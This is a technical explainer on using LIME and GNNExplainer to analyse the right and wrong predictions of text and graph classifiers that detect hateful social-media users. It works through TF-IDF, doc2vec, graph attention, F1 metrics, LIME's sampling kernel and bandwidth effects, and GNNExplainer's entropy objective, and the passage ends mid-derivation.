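# LIME and GNNExplainer in error analysis: explaining the successes and failures of text and graph classifiers

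## What do text and graph classifiers do, and what is an explanation of a prediction?

LIME and GNNExplainer are methods for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new cases. LIME explains a prediction about a text by listing the words that most influenced it. GNNExplainer explains the label predicted for one member of a network by identifying the connections, and therefore the neighbours, that most influenced it. Researchers use both in error analysis, which examines individual right and wrong predictions to find out when and why a model fails.

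LIME and GNNExplainer have both been used to explain classifiers that detect hateful users on social media. These classifiers label each user as hateful or not based on their posts, and perhaps on whom they follow or retweet. Das, Saha and colleagues (2021), in *You too Brutus! Trapping Hateful Users in Social Media*, built text and graph classifiers for this task on Gab and Twitter, then examined the best text model's errors with LIME and the best graph model's errors with GNNExplainer. People labelled the users. For Gab, two doctoral students read users' posts and judged whether each user endorsed content that humiliates, attacks or insults others for their race, religion, disability or similar traits. The resulting dataset has 423 hateful and 375 non-hateful users.

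### From posts to a probability

A text classifier takes a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, as input, so each user's posts must first be converted into one. Das and colleagues removed links, mentions, hashtags and emoticons and joined all of a user's posts into one document. The simplest vector has one entry per word in the vocabulary and records how often that word occurs in the document. Common words like "the" dominate these counts, so many systems use TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) instead. In its basic form, TF-IDF multiplies a word's count by log(N/n), where N is the number of documents in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. With the natural log, a word that occurs in every document gets zero, while a word that occurs in 10 documents out of 1,000 gets about 4.6 per occurrence.

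Counts of single words lose word order and carry no information about meaning. Le and Mikolov (2014), in *Distributed Representations of Sentences and Documents*, point out that vectors of such counts put "powerful" as far from "strong" as from "Paris". Their alternative, now better known as doc2vec, learns a short vector for each document. Training starts from random vectors for all words and all documents. The algorithm takes a few consecutive words from a document, combines their vectors with the document's own vector, predicts the next word, and adjusts the vectors to improve the prediction. All documents share the word vectors, but each has its own document vector, which therefore captures information that the nearby words do not supply, such as the topic. For a document outside the training set, the algorithm keeps the word vectors fixed and adjusts only the new document's vector. Das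 and colleagues gave each user a doc2vec vector of 100 numbers.

Logistic regression turns that vector into a probability. It multiplies each of the 100 numbers x by a learned weight w, adds the products and a constant b, and squeezes the total z into the range from 0 to 1:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀x₁₀₀ + b

p(hateful) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a total of 2 gives 0.88, and a total of −2 gives 0.12. The classifier labels the user hateful if the probability is above some threshold, usually 0.5.

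Logistic regression is transparent when its inputs are word counts, because each weight belongs to one word. When the inputs are doc2vec vectors, each weight belongs to one of a hundred unnamed coordinates, and a single word affects many of them. Relating the predicted probability back to words then requires an extra tool, such as LIME.

Classifiers this simple are still in use, with some reason. *LLMs or Naive Bayes?* (Sada, Mishin and colleagues, 2026) compares them with large language models. Logistic regression trained on 10,000 labelled articles sorted news articles by topic with 88.4% accuracy, against 89.0% for a 27-billion-parameter language model that had seen no labelled examples. On the sentiment of product reviews, its accuracy was 88.7%, against a language model's 97.8%, though Sada and colleagues suspect that the language models had been trained on those public reviews. Neither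 task is hate detection, so these results are only a rough guide to it.

Some signs that a user is hateful lie outside the words they write. *Characterizing and Detecting Hateful Users on Twitter* (Ribeiro, Calais and colleagues, 2018) describes a short tweet saying, in effect, that something should have happened long ago. The tweet was a reply to one that mentioned the Holocaust, and the replier's profile carried white-supremacist imagery. A classifier given only the words of the reply is unlikely to recognize it as hateful. *GASTON* (2026) cites evidence of the opposite mistake, in which text-only detectors flag slurs that a community has reclaimed and uses supportively.

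### From a network to a label

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, and here each user is a node. In the Gab data, an edge means that one user follows another, and in the Twitter data, which Ribeiro and colleagues collected, it means that one user retweeted another. The Twitter graph has 100,386 users and about 2.3 million edges, and annotators labelled roughly 5,000 of the users.

A graph neural network starts with a vector for every node and recomputes all the vectors in rounds, or layers. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, the paper that introduced the method, split a layer into three steps:

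1. Message. For each pair of connected users i and j, the network computes a message from their current vectors h and the kind of relation r between them: mᵢⱼ = MSG(hᵢ, hⱼ, rᵢⱼ).
2. Aggregation. It combines the messages from all of user i's neighbours into one, for instance by averaging: Mᵢ = AGG(all mᵢⱼ).
3. Update. It merges the result with user i's own vector to get the new one: new hᵢ = UPDATE(Mᵢ, hᵢ).

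Training on the labelled users sets the adjustable numbers inside these functions, and the same functions then apply at every node.

A small example shows why the number of layers matters. Suppose three users are connected in a line, A–B–C, and each has a single number instead of a vector. C, who posts slurs, has 1, while A and B have 0. Each layer replaces a user's number with the average of that number and the neighbours' numbers. After one layer, B has 1/3 and A still has 0, because A's only neighbour had 0. After two layers, A has 1/6, so C's posts now count towards A's label even though A and C are not directly connected. In general, K such layers give each node a summary of everything within K steps of it (Tanis, Giannella and colleagues, 2024, *Introduction to Graph Neural Networks for Machine Learning Engineers*).

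Das and colleagues used two layers, so users three steps away have no effect on the prediction. The first layer reduces the 100 doc2vec numbers to 32, and the second reduces them to two, which a final function converts into the probabilities of "hateful" and "not hateful". Ying and colleagues call the part of the graph that can affect a prediction the computation graph. They point out that this subgraph and the features of its nodes contain all the information the model can use for that prediction, so an explanation only needs to draw on them. The graph classifier starts from the same doc2vec vectors as the text classifier, so comparing the two means comparing text alone with text plus network.

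Plain averaging treats all neighbours alike. Attention lets the network give them different weights, an idea that Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, brought to graphs early on. The best graph model on Gab and Twitter was a simpler design called AGNN, from Thekumparampil, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Attention-based Graph Neural Network for Semi-supervised Learning*. In AGNN the weight of neighbour j for user i depends on how similar their current vectors are:

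weight of j for i = exp(β · cos(hᵢ, hⱼ)) / (sum of the same expression over i and all of i's neighbours)

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, equal to 1 when they point the same way, and β is a single number that each layer learns. Suppose β is 2 and a user has two neighbours, with cosines of 0.9 and 0.1. The user's own vector gets a weight of 0.50, the similar neighbour 0.41 and the dissimilar one 0.08. If β were 0, each would get a weight of one third, which is plain averaging. The sum always includes the user's own vector so that the user's text is not lost.

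Thekumparampil and colleagues suggest that these weights offer some insight into which neighbours mattered. Ying and colleagues object to using them as explanations of individual predictions, because the weight on a connection stays the same whichever user's label one wants to explain, while the connection may be essential to one label and irrelevant to another.

Aggregation helps only if neighbours are informative. Homophily is the tendency of connected nodes to share a label, and one common measure of it is the fraction of edges that join two nodes of the same class. Where homophily is high, as Tanis and colleagues describe, aggregation pools similar cases and averages out noise. Where it is low, aggregation mixes the classes and makes them harder to separate. Hateful users on Twitter do seem to cluster. Ribeiro and colleagues found that 41% of their retweets went to other hateful users,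 and calculated that they were 71 times more likely to retweet a hateful user than expected from the number of such users in the graph. Strong clustering is a safe conclusion, but the exact multiple is uncertain, because annotators labelled only about one user in twenty and the researchers chose whom to label partly by closeness, in the same retweet graph, to users of hateful terms.

*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes newer graph neural networks that take their text vectors from large language models instead of word counts. Chen and Yu (2025), in *When Large Language Models Do Not Work*, report that a graph neural network beat 12 language models at detecting uncivil comments on Wikipedia. In their graph, each node is a comment and edges join comments with similar wording, so the result is little evidence of whether it helps to know who is connected to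 whom.

### Counting errors and studying them

A classifier for hateful users can make two kinds of errors. A false positive is a harmless user it flags, and a false negative is a hateful user it misses. Precision is the share of flagged users who are hateful, and recall is the share of hateful users the classifier flags.

Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are right, is a poor measure of a classifier when one class is rare. The Twitter data contain 544 hateful and 4,427 normal users, so a classifier that never flags anybody classifies 89% of them correctly. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a text model, based on decision trees, that had a lower accuracy of 84.4% but did find hateful users.

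The F1 score combines precision and recall for one class. With TP for correctly flagged cases, FP for false positives and FN for false negatives, it is

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores of the classes, so the rare class counts as much as the common one. The classifier that flags nobody has an F1 of 0.94 for normal users and 0 for hateful ones, which gives a macro F1 of 0.47. Das and colleagues chose macro F1 because of this imbalance in the Twitter data. A trivial classifier can also score well when the harmful class is the common one. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) tested a Polish safety classifier on a set where 97% of the texts are labelled "crime". A rule that gives every text only that label scores 0.910 on micro F1, which pools all decisions instead of averaging over classes.

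Macro F1 scores from different papers may not be comparable, because two formulas share the name. One of them averages precision and recall over the classes before combining them. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) reports that the two formulas can give scores that differ by as much as 0.5.

Even a well-chosen score such as F1 doesn't show which kind of error a model makes, because FP and FN enter its formula only as a sum. For example, one classifier on the Twitter data might miss 144 hateful users and wrongly flag 56 normal ones, while another misses only 44 but wrongly flags 206. Both would have an F1 of exactly 0.80 for the hateful class, and their macro F1 scores would be 0.889 and 0.886. A platform would still strongly prefer one of them, depending on whether it thinks missing hateful users or flagging normal ones is worse.

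The score also doesn't show why any of the errors happened. The classifier might have missed the 144 users because they write in code words, because they post too little for a useful vector, or because a careless annotator mislabelled them, and each cause needs a different fix. High scores need explaining too. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) showed that published results on popular datasets drop a great deal under more realistic conditions, when the bias from focused rather than random sampling is reduced. Part of the classifiers' apparent skill at recognising abuse came from how people had gathered the data.

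Error analysis therefore examines individual users. An analyst selects users whom one model classified correctly and the other did not, then reads their posts and checks their neighbours. This shows why a person would call a user hateful, but explaining why the classifier did not requires some access to what it computed.

### Explaining one prediction

A post-hoc, or after-the-fact, explanation describes what in the input led a trained classifier to a particular output, without changing the classifier. LIME's explanation is a short list of words with weights, while GNNExplainer's is a small piece of the graph around the user, from which an analyst can identify the most influential neighbours.

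In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities of an explanation that people often confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the model's reasoning, and plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person.

An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, as an invented example shows. A text classifier flags a user as hateful with probability 0.92, and the explanation lists four ethnic slurs from the user's posts. Removing the slurs lowers the probability only to 0.90, but removing the name of a radio host whom the user often mentions lowers it to 0.30. The classifier learned to rely on the name because hateful users in the training data happened to mention the host far more than other users did. The list of slurs is therefore plausible to a moderator but unfaithful to the classifier. Someone who relied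 on it would not expect the classifier to flag the host's critics or to miss users who post slurs but never mention the host. An explanation that gave only the host's name would be faithful, although it would look like a malfunction.

So nobody can check faithfulness by looking at the list. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge an explanation, they would not need it. An explanation can also help people in their work without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the highlighted content words and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. Unfaithful explanations are most dangerous when people base decisions on them. Their example is a judge who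 sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any method to be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. On that view, LIME's explanations of the same classifier could be reliable for users who post slurs daily but unreliable for those who use coded language.

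## How does LIME choose the top words?

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". (This is a different Ribeiro from the one who collected the Twitter data.) "Model-agnostic" means that LIME only sends texts to the classifier and receives probabilities, without access to its inner workings, so it works the same way for logistic regression and for a large neural network. "Local" means that the explanation covers one text and altered versions of it, not the classifier as a whole. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME's many modified versions, reports that more than 21,000 papers had cited the method by January 2025.

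### The algorithm

Take a text with d distinct words and a classifier that gives it some probability of being hateful. LIME explains that probability in five steps:

1. It makes thousands of damaged copies of the text. For each copy it draws a number s between 1 and d at random, then deletes s randomly chosen words. A deleted word disappears from every place where it occurred.
2. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the probability of "hateful".
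3. It gives each copy a closeness score between 0 and 1, which is higher the less of the text is missing.
4. It fits a surrogate model, a simple formula that imitates the classifier on these copies. Close copies count for more in the fit.
5. It reports the K words with the largest weights in that formula, positive or negative.

The surrogate is linear:

g(z′) = w₀ + w₁z′₁ + w₂z′₂ + … + w_d z′_d

Here z′ⱼ is 1 if the copy still contains word j and 0 otherwise, and wⱼ is the weight of word j. A word with a positive weight tends to raise the probability of "hateful", and a word with a negative weight tends to lower it.

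Because the surrogate approximates a probability, its weights are in units of probability. The LIME code repository illustrates this with a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into atheism and Christianity. The classifier gave one post a 0.57 probability of atheism. Two of the top words were "Host" and "NNTP", which come from the message header and had weights of 0.14 and 0.12. Deleting both words should therefore lower the probability to about 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31, and the classifier's actual output was close to that.

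The surrogate's only inputs are the presence or absence of each word, even when the classifier uses other features. LIME can therefore produce a list of words for a classifier whose inputs are a hundred unnamed doc2vec coordinates. This also limits what an explanation can contain. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", which no list of image patches can explain. A text classifier whose predictions depend on document length would pose a similar problem.

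LIME also considers only words that occur in the text. If a classifier misses a hateful user because the user never writes the slurs the classifier relies on, those slurs cannot appear among the top words. The analyst sees which words lowered or raised the probability and has to work out what was missing.

### The objective and the closeness score

Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation ξ(x) of a text x as the surrogate that minimises a sum of two terms:

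ξ(x) = argmin over g of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

L measures how badly the surrogate g imitates the classifier f near x, and Ω measures how complicated g is. For text, Ω is zero if g uses at most K words and infinite if it uses more, so it acts as a hard limit on the length of the list. L is the locally weighted squared loss:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over the damaged copies z, and z′ is the list of ones and zeros that records which words each copy contains. The closeness score πₓ(z) comes from a function called a kernel:

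πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is a distance between the copy and the original, and the kernel width σ sets how quickly closeness falls as D grows.

Finding the best K words exactly would mean comparing every possible set of K words, and there are about 2 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose 10 words out of 200. The 2016 paper therefore uses a shortcut called K-Lasso. Lasso is a form of regression that penalises the total absolute size of the weights, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. K-Lasso relaxes this penalty, letting words into the formula a few at a time, until K words have entered. It then recalculates their weights by ordinary least squares.

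By default, according to its documentation, the LIME software uses ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the weights and so shrinks them without setting them to zero. It uses 5,000 samples, including the intact text, and reports 10 words. To choose them, it fits a model to all the words and keeps those with the largest weights. If the analyst asks for six or fewer, it instead adds words one at a time, choosing the one that most improves the fit at each step. K-Lasso's way of selecting words is available only as an option.

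The default kernel width, or bandwidth, is 25. The code multiplies distances by 100, so this amounts to 0.25 on the usual scale. Its distance is the cosine distance, 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which here depends only on the share of words deleted. With s of the d distinct words gone and a bandwidth of ν, the closeness score is

π = exp(−(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / (2ν²))

With ν = 0.25, a copy that has lost a tenth of its distinct words has a closeness of 0.98, one that has lost half has 0.50, and one that has lost nine tenths has 0.02. Since s is equally likely to take any value from 1 to d, the average copy lacks about half the words. In a long text, copies that lack more than half hold about 18% of the total closeness. LIME's "local" neighbourhood is therefore wide, and includes copies that differ from the original by far more than a word or two.

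### What the linear fit averages away

A linear surrogate gives each word one weight, but the effect of a word often depends on the words around it. Suppose a classifier estimates the probability that a review is negative, and its estimate depends only on whether the words "not" and "good" are present. The table shows its output for the four combinations, and the output of the linear surrogate that fits them best if all four count equally.

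| Words present | Classifier | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| "not" and "good" | 0.9 | 0.725 |
| only "not" | 0.6 | 0.775 |
| only "good" | 0.1 | 0.275 |
| neither | 0.5 | 0.325 |

The surrogate's weight for "not" is +0.45, the average of +0.8 and +0.1. Adding "not" raises the probability of a negative review by 0.8 when the text contains "good" and by 0.1 when it doesn't. The weight for "good" is −0.05, the average of +0.3 and −0.4. Adding "good" raises the probability from 0.6 to 0.9 when the text contains "not" and lowers it from 0.5 to 0.1 when it doesn't.

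An analyst who reads these weights as the newsgroup example suggests would expect removing "good" from the review to raise the probability from 0.90 to 0.95, but the probability falls to 0.60. Both the size and the sign of the weight are wrong for this review, because the review contains "not" and half of the data behind the weight comes from texts without it. The list also doesn't show that the two words work as a pair.

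Along with the weights, the software returns the surrogate's prediction for the intact text and R², the share of the variation in the classifier's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. Here the surrogate predicts 0.725 where the classifier gave 0.9, and R² is 0.63. An analyst can tell from numbers like these that the linear formula is missing something, but not which words are responsible.

Other methods that average over random deletions lose the same information. One is FRED, which Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) propose in *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions*. A word's FRED score is the average prediction over all copies minus the average over the copies that lack the word. If the four combinations are equally common, "not" scores +0.225 and "good" −0.025, half of LIME's weights. FRED can partly make up for the lost information because it also searches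 for small groups of words whose joint removal lowers the prediction.

### What the weights settle around

LIME generates its copies at random, so its weights change somewhat from run to run. In *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, Mardaoui and Garreau (2021) analysed the default code, without the step that selects K words, for classifiers that read TF-IDF vectors. In their main theorem, they proved that the weights settle around a fixed vector as the number of copies grows. The weights are therefore estimates of this vector, which depends only on the classifier, the text and LIME's settings.

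For a long text and a very large bandwidth, which makes all copies count equally, the formula for this vector becomes simple:

weight of word j ≈ 3 · (A(j) − average of A(k) over all words k)

A(j) is the classifier's average output over the copies that still contain word j. A word gets a large weight if the copies containing it score higher than the copies containing a typical word.

This formula shows that "not" and "good" get the same weights in a long review where no other word matters as they do on their own. In such a review, a third of the damaged copies keep both words, a third keep neither, a sixth keep only "not", and a sixth keep only "good". The average output is 0.80 over the copies that keep "not", 0.63 over those that keep "good", and 0.65 over those that keep any other given word. Multiplying the differences from 0.65 by three again gives +0.45 for "not" and −0.05 for "good".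 More samples would not help, since the weights settle around these values.

Averaging has advantages too, as one of Mardaoui and Garreau's decision trees shows. The tree outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything", and otherwise outputs 0. If a review contains all three words, deleting any one of them changes nothing, because either "food" or the other pair remains. Testing one word at a time would therefore suggest that none of them matters. LIME deletes many words at once, so it finds all three. For a long text and a large bandwidth, the formulas give a weight of about 0.7 to "food", 0.2 each to "about" and "everything", and almost nothing to the rest. Mardaoui and Garreau ran LIME 100 times on a restaurant review with 35 distinct words, and the weights matched their predictions. They conclude that LIME explains small trees of this kind correctly,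 giving large weights to the words the tree uses and small weights to the others. However, the list doesn't show that "about" affects the output only together with "everything".

For a linear model, the weight of a word is approximately

1.36 × (the model's coefficient for the word) × (the word's TF-IDF value in the text)

The factor is above 1 because the code scales each TF-IDF vector to length 1, so removing some words increases the values of the rest. The formula assumes a large bandwidth and a text that no single word dominates, but it also predicted the weights well at the default bandwidth. It implies that a word's rank depends on its TF-IDF value in the text as well as its coefficient. For example, a word with a coefficient of 2 and a TF-IDF value of 0.1 gets a LIME weight of about 0.27, while a word with a coefficient of 1 and a value of 0.3 gets about 0.41 and ranks higher. This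 ranking is reasonable for explaining one prediction, but it would mislead someone who assumed the top words were the classifier's strongest signals in general. The result applies only roughly to logistic regression, because LIME approximates the probability, which is a curved function of the linear total.

If a model's output is the sum of the outputs of several smaller models, as in a random forest, then each word's LIME weight is the sum of its weights in the smaller models, apart from sampling noise. So LIME's behaviour on small trees carries over to a forest of small trees, although a large forest may contain many interactions like the one between "not" and "good".

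Mardaoui and Garreau could not prove that LIME for text always gives a weight of zero to a word the classifier ignores, except in special cases such as a classifier that only checks whether one given word is present. Garreau and von Luxburg had earlier proved the corresponding result for LIME on tabular data.

Nor does their theorem offer a practical guarantee that 5,000 samples are enough. To bring the weights within a distance ε of the fixed vector, except with probability η, it requires a number of samples on the order of

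n ≳ d⁹ · e^(10/ν²) · log(8d/η) / ε²

Doubling the number of distinct words multiplies this bound by more than 500. At the default bandwidth, the factor e^(10/ν²) alone is about 10⁶⁹, so nobody could run that many samples, even for a single sentence. The bound is almost certainly far too pessimistic. Mardaoui and Garreau conjecture that its dependence on d is too pessimistic, and in their experiments they saw no visible loss of accuracy between a text with 29 distinct words and one with 52. With only 50 samples, however, the weights varied wildly. One can check whether 5,000 samples are enough for a particular text by running LIME several times.

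### How the bandwidth can change the sign of a word

The fixed vector depends on the bandwidth, so even a perfectly stable explanation partly reflects a setting that the analyst chose or left at its default. In one explanation that Mardaoui and Garreau examined, the weight of the word "came" was negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth and find the default unsatisfactory in many respects.

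The "not good" classifier shows how such a flip comes about. For a long review in which only these two words matter, Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas give "good" the following weights:

| Bandwidth | Weight of "good" |
|---|---|
| very large | −0.05 |
| 0.25 (default) | +0.04 |
| 0.1 | +0.16 |

A smaller bandwidth puts more emphasis on nearly intact copies. Most of those still contain "not", and next to "not", "good" raises the probability of a negative review. As the bandwidth shrinks towards zero, the weight of "good" approaches +0.3, the true effect of deleting "good" from the full review. All of these weights correctly summarise the same classifier over neighbourhoods of different sizes.

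A very small bandwidth would make the weights noisier, because few copies are nearly intact and most of the 5,000 samples would have almost no influence. In the restaurant-review tree, it would also bring back the problem of deleting one word at a time.

Other implementations of LIME use different settings. The documentation of ELI5, a Python package with its own version, warns that changing the neighbourhood size can produce opposite explanations. Interpreto, a newer package, uses only 100 damaged copies by default and deletes each word with a probability of 0.5. Almost every copy of a 1,000-word text would then keep between 450 and 550 words, and none would resemble the original. A statement that a word was "important according to LIME" is therefore incomplete without the package, the number of samples and the bandwidth. An analyst who relies on the sign of a weight can rerun LIME with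 half and double the bandwidth and discard any word whose weight changes sign.

### When the classifier reads doc2vec vectors

In Mardaoui and Garreau's experiments, the reviews had a few dozen distinct words and the classifiers took TF-IDF values as input. Das and colleagues' text classifier takes a doc2vec vector of all of a user's posts, which is much less favourable for LIME.

The first is the length of the documents. Suppose a user's posts contain 1,000 distinct words. LIME must then estimate 1,000 weights from 5,000 samples. Only about five of those samples lack exactly one word, so for nearly every word, no sample shows the effect of removing that word alone. Its weight is estimated from copies that lack hundreds of other words as well. The theoretical bound on the number of samples is about 500 billion times larger than for a text of 50 distinct words. Experiments suggest that the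 bound is loose, but they did not include texts anywhere near this long.

In a long document, the influence may also be spread over many words. If the classifier reacts to the general tone of hundreds of posts, LIME may give no word a weight above one or two percentage points, but it still lists ten words. An analyst who doesn't read the weights can't distinguish this list from one in which a single slur accounts for most of the prediction. And because LIME deletes every occurrence of a word at once, the weight measures the combined effect of all the occurrences and doesn't show which post mattered.

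LIME's documentation recommends a different mode for classifiers that use word order. This mode treats each occurrence of a word separately and replaces it with a placeholder instead of deleting it. Doc2vec uses word order to some extent, since it learns from short runs of consecutive words. But this mode makes the problem of length worse, because a document has many more occurrences than distinct words.

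The second difficulty is randomness inside the classifier. When doc2vec converts a new text to a vector, it starts from a random one. Andre (2018) reported an effect of this in *gensim.models.doc2vec.Doc2Vec.infer_vector produces different vectors for the same input*, a question on the mailing list for gensim, a widely used Python package that includes doc2vec. Converting the same list of words twice gave vectors that differed in every entry. Gordon Mohr replied that this is expected. Converting a new text is a restricted form of training, and training uses random numbers at the start and along the way. Repeated calls can therefore give different vectors unless the programmer takes extra steps to prevent it.

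So the same user can get slightly different probabilities on two occasions, even before LIME deletes anything. In LIME's samples, this noise mixes with the effects of the deletions. If the samples count equally and the text is long, noise with a standard deviation of τ in each prediction gives each word's weight a standard error of about τ√(6/n), where n is the number of samples. With τ = 0.05 and 5,000 samples, that is about 0.002. This is negligible for a short post in which a slur has a weight of 0.3, but it is enough to change which words make the list for a document of 1,000 words whose weights are mostly a few thousandths. It is better to convert the text several times and see how much the probability varies than to fix the random seed, which would make the list repeatable but still based on one arbitrary draw.

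The damaged copies are also strange inputs for such a model. Lopardo and colleagues describe a common criticism that deleting or masking words produces meaningless sentences unlike anything in the training data. FRED can avoid this by replacing a word with a random one of the same part of speech. Le and Mikolov designed doc2vec to accept texts of any length, so a thousand-word document cut down to three scattered words still gets a vector, and the classifier still returns a probability for it. The closeness score gives such extreme copies little weight, but copies missing a third of their words still score about 0.76, and they too are unlike real posts.

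The mathematical results in LIME's favour don't cover doc2vec classifiers. This doesn't prove that LIME's top words are wrong for them, but any reason to trust a particular list has to come from tests on the classifier being explained.

### Choosing which cases to inspect

LIME explains one text at a time, and reading the explanations for thousands of users is impractical. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore added submodular pick, a method for choosing a small set of cases whose explanations together cover as many important words as possible with little repetition.

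It starts by running LIME on many texts and putting the absolute weights in a table W, with a row for each text i and a column for each word j. The importance of a word is the square root of its column total:

Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ)

A word that appears in many explanations, or has large weights in a few, gets a high importance. The coverage of a set of texts is the total importance of the words that appear in at least one of their explanations, with each word counted once. The algorithm picks the text with the highest coverage, then repeatedly adds the text that contributes the most new coverage, until it has as many texts as the analyst is willing to read.

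For example, suppose LIME has explained the predictions for four users:

| User | Top words and absolute weights |
|---|---|
| 1 | slur A 0.40, slur B 0.49 |
| 2 | slur A 0.41 |
| 3 | radio host's name 0.25 |
| 4 | radio host's name 0.24, "invade" 0.16 |

The column totals are 0.81, 0.49, 0.49 and 0.16, so the importances are 0.9 for slur A, 0.7 for slur B, 0.7 for the host's name and 0.4 for "invade". User 1 has the highest coverage, 1.6, and comes first. User 2 would then add nothing, user 3 would add 0.7 and user 4 would add 1.1, so user 4 comes second. An analyst with time for two cases sees the slurs once and also learns that the classifier reacts to a radio host's name. Picking the two users with the largest single weights would have given two explanations about slurs.

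This greedy method doesn't always find the best possible set, but it always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best coverage. The guarantee holds because coverage is submodular, which also gives the method its name. Submodular means that a text never adds more coverage to a set than it would add to a smaller set contained in it. In Ribeiro and colleagues' experiments, people chose the better of two classifiers more often with cases picked this way than with random ones.

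By default, the version in the LIME code explains 1,000 randomly drawn texts and returns five. At 5,000 samples per text, that takes five million classifier calls, and for a doc2vec classifier each call includes converting a text into a vector. The method uses only the weights from the individual explanations, so every weakness in those explanations also affects its results. If LIME wrongly ranks a word highly in many texts, the method will treat that word as important, which will influence which cases the analyst reads.

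For error analysis, the choice of texts to start from matters most. Submodular pick ignores whether a prediction was right, so an analyst who wants to understand false negatives has to give it only the hateful users whom the classifier missed. Even then, it selects varied cases rather than typical ones. If the classifier missed two of five selected users because of coded language, the analyst cannot tell whether coded language explains 40% of the misses or 4%. Estimating that share requires a random sample of the errors.

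## How does GNNExplainer choose the influential neighbours?

GNNExplainer explains a user's label by weakening the connections around that user and measuring how the classifier's output changes. It runs the graph classifier itself repeatedly, rather than fitting a surrogate model, and adjusts how much of each connection it keeps until a small part of the graph is enough to produce the label. It makes these adjustments using gradients, which measure how the output would change if a connection became slightly weaker or stronger. Unlike LIME, it therefore needs access to the network's internals. Ying and colleagues still call it model-agnostic because it works for any graph neural network that consists of message, aggregation and update steps.

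GNNExplainer searches only the user's computation graph, which for a two-layer network contains everyone within two steps of the user. This graph had fewer than 100 nodes in Ying and colleagues' experiments, but it can be much larger on social media. The Twitter graph has about 23 retweet links per user, so a typical user has several hundred others within two steps.

### From mutual information to conditional entropy

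A simple classifier illustrates the derivation. A user has four neighbours, two hateful and two harmless, who send the messages +2, +2, −1 and −1. The network averages the messages to get +0.5, then adds −0.2 from the user's own posts. The total, or logit, is 0.3, which corresponds to a probability of 0.57, so the classifier labels the user hateful.

Ying and colleagues look for the subgraph S, including the features of its nodes, that has the highest mutual information with the prediction Y:

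MI(Y, S) = H(Y) − H(Y | S)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. With two labels and a probability p for one of them, it equals −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). It is 0 when the classifier is certain and reaches its maximum, about 0.69 with natural logs, at p = 0.5. The first term, H(Y), doesn't depend on the subgraph, because training is over and the classifier no longer changes. Maximising the difference therefore means minimising the second term, the conditional entropy:

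H(Y | S) = −Σ P(c | S) · log P(c | S), summed over the labels c

(Mutual information in the textbook sense averages over all values of both variables. Here the second term concerns one particular subgraph.)

In the example, there are 16 ways to keep or block the four messages. If the network still divides by four when some are blocked, keeping the two +2 messages and blocking the other two gives the lowest entropy. The logit rises to 0.8 and the probability to 0.69, and the entropy falls from 0.68 to 0.62.

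So the best subgraph makes the classifier more confident than the full graph does. Unlike LIME's surrogate, GNNExplainer doesn't aim to reproduce the original probability. Ying and colleagues describe its task as removing noise from the computation graph, and in this example the "noise" is two neighbours who lower the label's probability.

Minimising entropy can also select neighbours that support the opposite label, because entropy is low when the classifier is confident of either label. If the user's own contribution were −0.45, the classifier would still label them hateful, with a probability of 0.51. Keeping only the hateful neighbours would raise this probability to 0.63 (entropy 0.66), while keeping only the harmless ones would lower it to 0.28 (entropy 0.59). The entropy objective would therefore select the harmless neighbours as the explanation for "hateful". Ying and colleagues write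 that the best subgraph in effect maximises the probability of the predicted label, but minimising entropy doesn't guarantee this. In practice, they use a loss that targets the predicted label.

### From subgraphs to an edge mask

Checking every subgraph is only possible for tiny neighbourhoods, because a neighbourhood with thirty connections already has about a billion subgraphs. Ying and colleagues therefore give each connection a number between 0 and 1 instead of either keeping or dropping it. These numbers form the edge mask.

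To justify this, they treat the subgraph as random. Each connection survives independently, with a probability equal to its mask value, and the goal is to minimise the average entropy over all the subgraphs that could result. Calculating that average would again require a great many subgraphs. So they swap the order of the two operations and calculate the entropy of the average graph:

average of H(Y | S) over random subgraphs S → H(Y | average of S)

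The right-hand side takes a single run of the classifier, with each connection at the strength its mask value gives.

Ying and colleagues justify this swap with Jensen's inequality, which relates the average of a function to the function of an average if the function is convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere. They then state that for neural networks the convexity assumption "does not hold". They also call the new expression an upper bound, but for a convex function Jensen's inequality makes it a lower bound.

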